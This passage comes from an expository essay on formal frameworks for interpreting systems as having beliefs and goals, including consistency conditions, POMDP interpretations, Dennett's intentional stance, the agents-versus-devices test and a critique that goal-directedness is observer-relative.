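| Wet or dry with equal chances each day | Right 80% of the time | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Same as the day before, 90% of the time | Always right | 1 and 0 |
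| Same as the day before, 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time | No consistent choice |

In the third row, today's belief should depend on yesterday's reading. A reasoner who was 80% sure of rain yesterday and gets another wet reading should now be 92% sure, while one who was 20% sure yesterday should be only 58% sure after the same reading. The machine is in state W in both cases, so it cannot hold both beliefs, and no other choice of beliefs is consistent either. The first two rows are both consistent, so the machine's dynamics rule out some interpretations but leave more than one.

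The condition does not depend on the real weather, so the machine would still be consistent in a desert, although its beliefs about rain would be wrong. By contrast, the free energy principle derives a system's beliefs from its actual surroundings.

The condition is also very sensitive to noise. Virgo and colleagues show that if every input leaves some chance, however small, of moving from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations attribute the same beliefs to every state. Even a one-in-a-million chance of storing the wrong reading would rule out both interpretations of the rain machine. Physical systems are rarely that reliable, so an investigator would need an approximate version of the condition, which they leave for later work.

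### Several goals for one machine

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the method to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent receives rewards that depend on its actions and on a hidden state it can only partly observe. An observer can interpret a machine as solving such a problem if its beliefs are consistent and its output in every state m is the best action for the belief it holds there:

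output(m) = π\*(ψ(m)),

where π\* is the optimal rule for choosing actions. The machine never has to receive the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

Suppose the rain machine now has an output, taking an umbrella in state W and leaving it behind in state D. On one interpretation, the sensor is right 80% of the time and the goal is to stay dry, with a penalty of 10 for rain without an umbrella and 5 for carrying one. Leaving the umbrella behind has an average penalty of 8 in state W and 2 in state D, so it is better to take it in W and leave it in D. The same behaviour is optimal for any carrying penalty between 2 and 8.

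A second interpretation reverses both the beliefs and the goal. Under it, the sensor is wrong 80% of the time, and the machine uses the umbrella as a parasol, with a penalty of 10 for being in the sun without it. In state W the machine is 80% sure of sunshine, so it should again take the umbrella. The machine's states, inputs and outputs can't show which interpretation is right. Changing the weather wouldn't help either, because both interpretations predict the same output for every reading.

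*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows how general the problem is. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An interpretation consists of an imagined environment and a success event, and the agent's goal is to make success happen at least once. The paper proves that every system has such an interpretation. For example, any behaviour is optimal in an imagined environment where no action can affect the chance of success.

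They also prove that a behaviour is the only optimal one for some interpretation exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic system, the observer can construct such an interpretation by imagining a world in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A falling stone could then have the goal of falling exactly as it does. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the full mathematics.

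McGregor and colleagues also show that beliefs inferred from optimal behaviour may differ from what the evidence supports. Suppose an agent's first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to situation X, and otherwise fails and leads to situation Y. The agent cannot tell X from Y. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B a first success in Y. The agent needs only one success, so it should choose B, even though it is probably in X. Their "value-laden filtering" rule therefore attributes to it the belief that it is in Y. An investigator who expected the agent's beliefs to match the evidence would misread its behaviour.

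McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not rank interpretations. Dennett thought the intentional stance was much more useful for some systems than for others, and the stone's elaborate goal clearly does not usefully explain why it falls.

### Weighing an agent against a device

A ranking needs some measure of how well an interpretation explains behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. An agent explanation names a goal and derives the actions from it. A device explanation lists which output follows which input. If the two are equally likely at the outset, then after observing a series of actions,

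P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the average probability of those actions over all the agent explanations under consideration, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and M_device is the same average for devices.

Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the comparison. Newtonian physics predicts a stone's path directly, but saying that the stone "wanted" to reach the ground would leave its parabola to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are short. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers when described as a device, but its goal, to win at Go, is easy to state.

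The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An object moves one cell at a time, and the task is to decide whether it is an agent heading for a balloon or a device just reacting to what is in front of it. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. A device's move depends on its last move and the kind of cell ahead, which together give 24 possible situations.

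Suppose the object takes ten steps to the right across empty cells, straight towards a distant red balloon, with the other balloons behind the object. An agent that seeks the red balloon makes ten correct moves in a row with probability 1/11, averaged over all rates of mistakes. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so M_agent is about 1/44. Only one of the 24 situations occurs, and a device makes the same ten moves with probability 1/286, averaged over all the ways it might respond to that situation. The probability that the object is an agent is therefore about 87%.

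This is a surprisingly confident conclusion about an object that has only moved in a straight line, and it depends heavily on which alternatives are considered. If the only devices considered were four that each keep to one direction, with the same allowance for mistakes, the probability would be 50%. If those devices never made mistakes, it would be 8%. A winding route to the balloon would be better evidence than a straight one, because it would be harder to reproduce with a simple device.

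Orseau and colleagues consider making the comparison less arbitrary by including every computable device and giving shorter programs more weight. But a device program can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length to the description. They therefore also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. This would favour agent explanations, because devices would be penalised for calculations that agent explanations can use without penalty, so they suggest lowering the weight of agent explanations to compensate.

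The method allows for an agent occasionally changing its goal, so it could detect some goals that a search for permanent attractors would miss. But it uses only behaviour, so it would give the self-making chemical and the ball on the two-dip track the same score. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) note that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids. Xu and Rivera look for signs of goal-directedness inside trained neural networks.

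### Whether the measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a given goal. Their example is a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze.

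If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for finding it, so random wandering is as "optimal" as a determined search. Every path is also equally good if a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way it goes. The black hole is an attractor whose basin covers the whole maze, so the mouse's reaching it is not evidence of what the mouse was trying to do. Rajcic and Søgaard regard these as technical problems that a better definition could fix. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system gets no credit for a goal it cannot affect, and that may be enough to fix them.

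A more serious problem is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat now or to secure a meal for later. An experimenter can rule out some of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with another food. But however many tests the experimenter runs, some goals will predict the same behavior in every test and different behavior in other situations. Adding a second mouse creates a practical problem, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

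Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system would settle the question. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow may actually be finding cheese. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

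This experiment is weak evidence that there are no goals to find. Very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so raw weights are a poor place to look. Running each network on a few test inputs would probably have revealed its task. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifier might explain the failure, although they believe there is a deeper reason.

The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard's general argument is that the observer's choices don't make the results arbitrary. Virgo and colleagues, following Dennett, hold that an observer chooses an interpretation, but the patterns that make it possible are real features of the system. For example, no consistent interpretation of the rain machine combines lasting weather with an unreliable sensor, and this is a fact about the machine. Likewise, the 87% for the object in the grid is the correct answer for one stated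 set of alternatives, much as a car has a definite speed relative to a stated frame of reference. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept such measurements as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions, but they reject the claim that the measurements reveal a goal the system has independently of any framework.

Facts about the system itself may also favour one framework. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set could consist of all the states in which the system still exists. A viability region derived from a pattern's own organisation is such a set. If rain would destroy the umbrella machine and sunshine would not harm it, that is a reason to interpret it as avoiding rain. This only helps with goals that bear on survival. If neither rain nor sunshine affected the machine, this criterion would not favour either interpretation.
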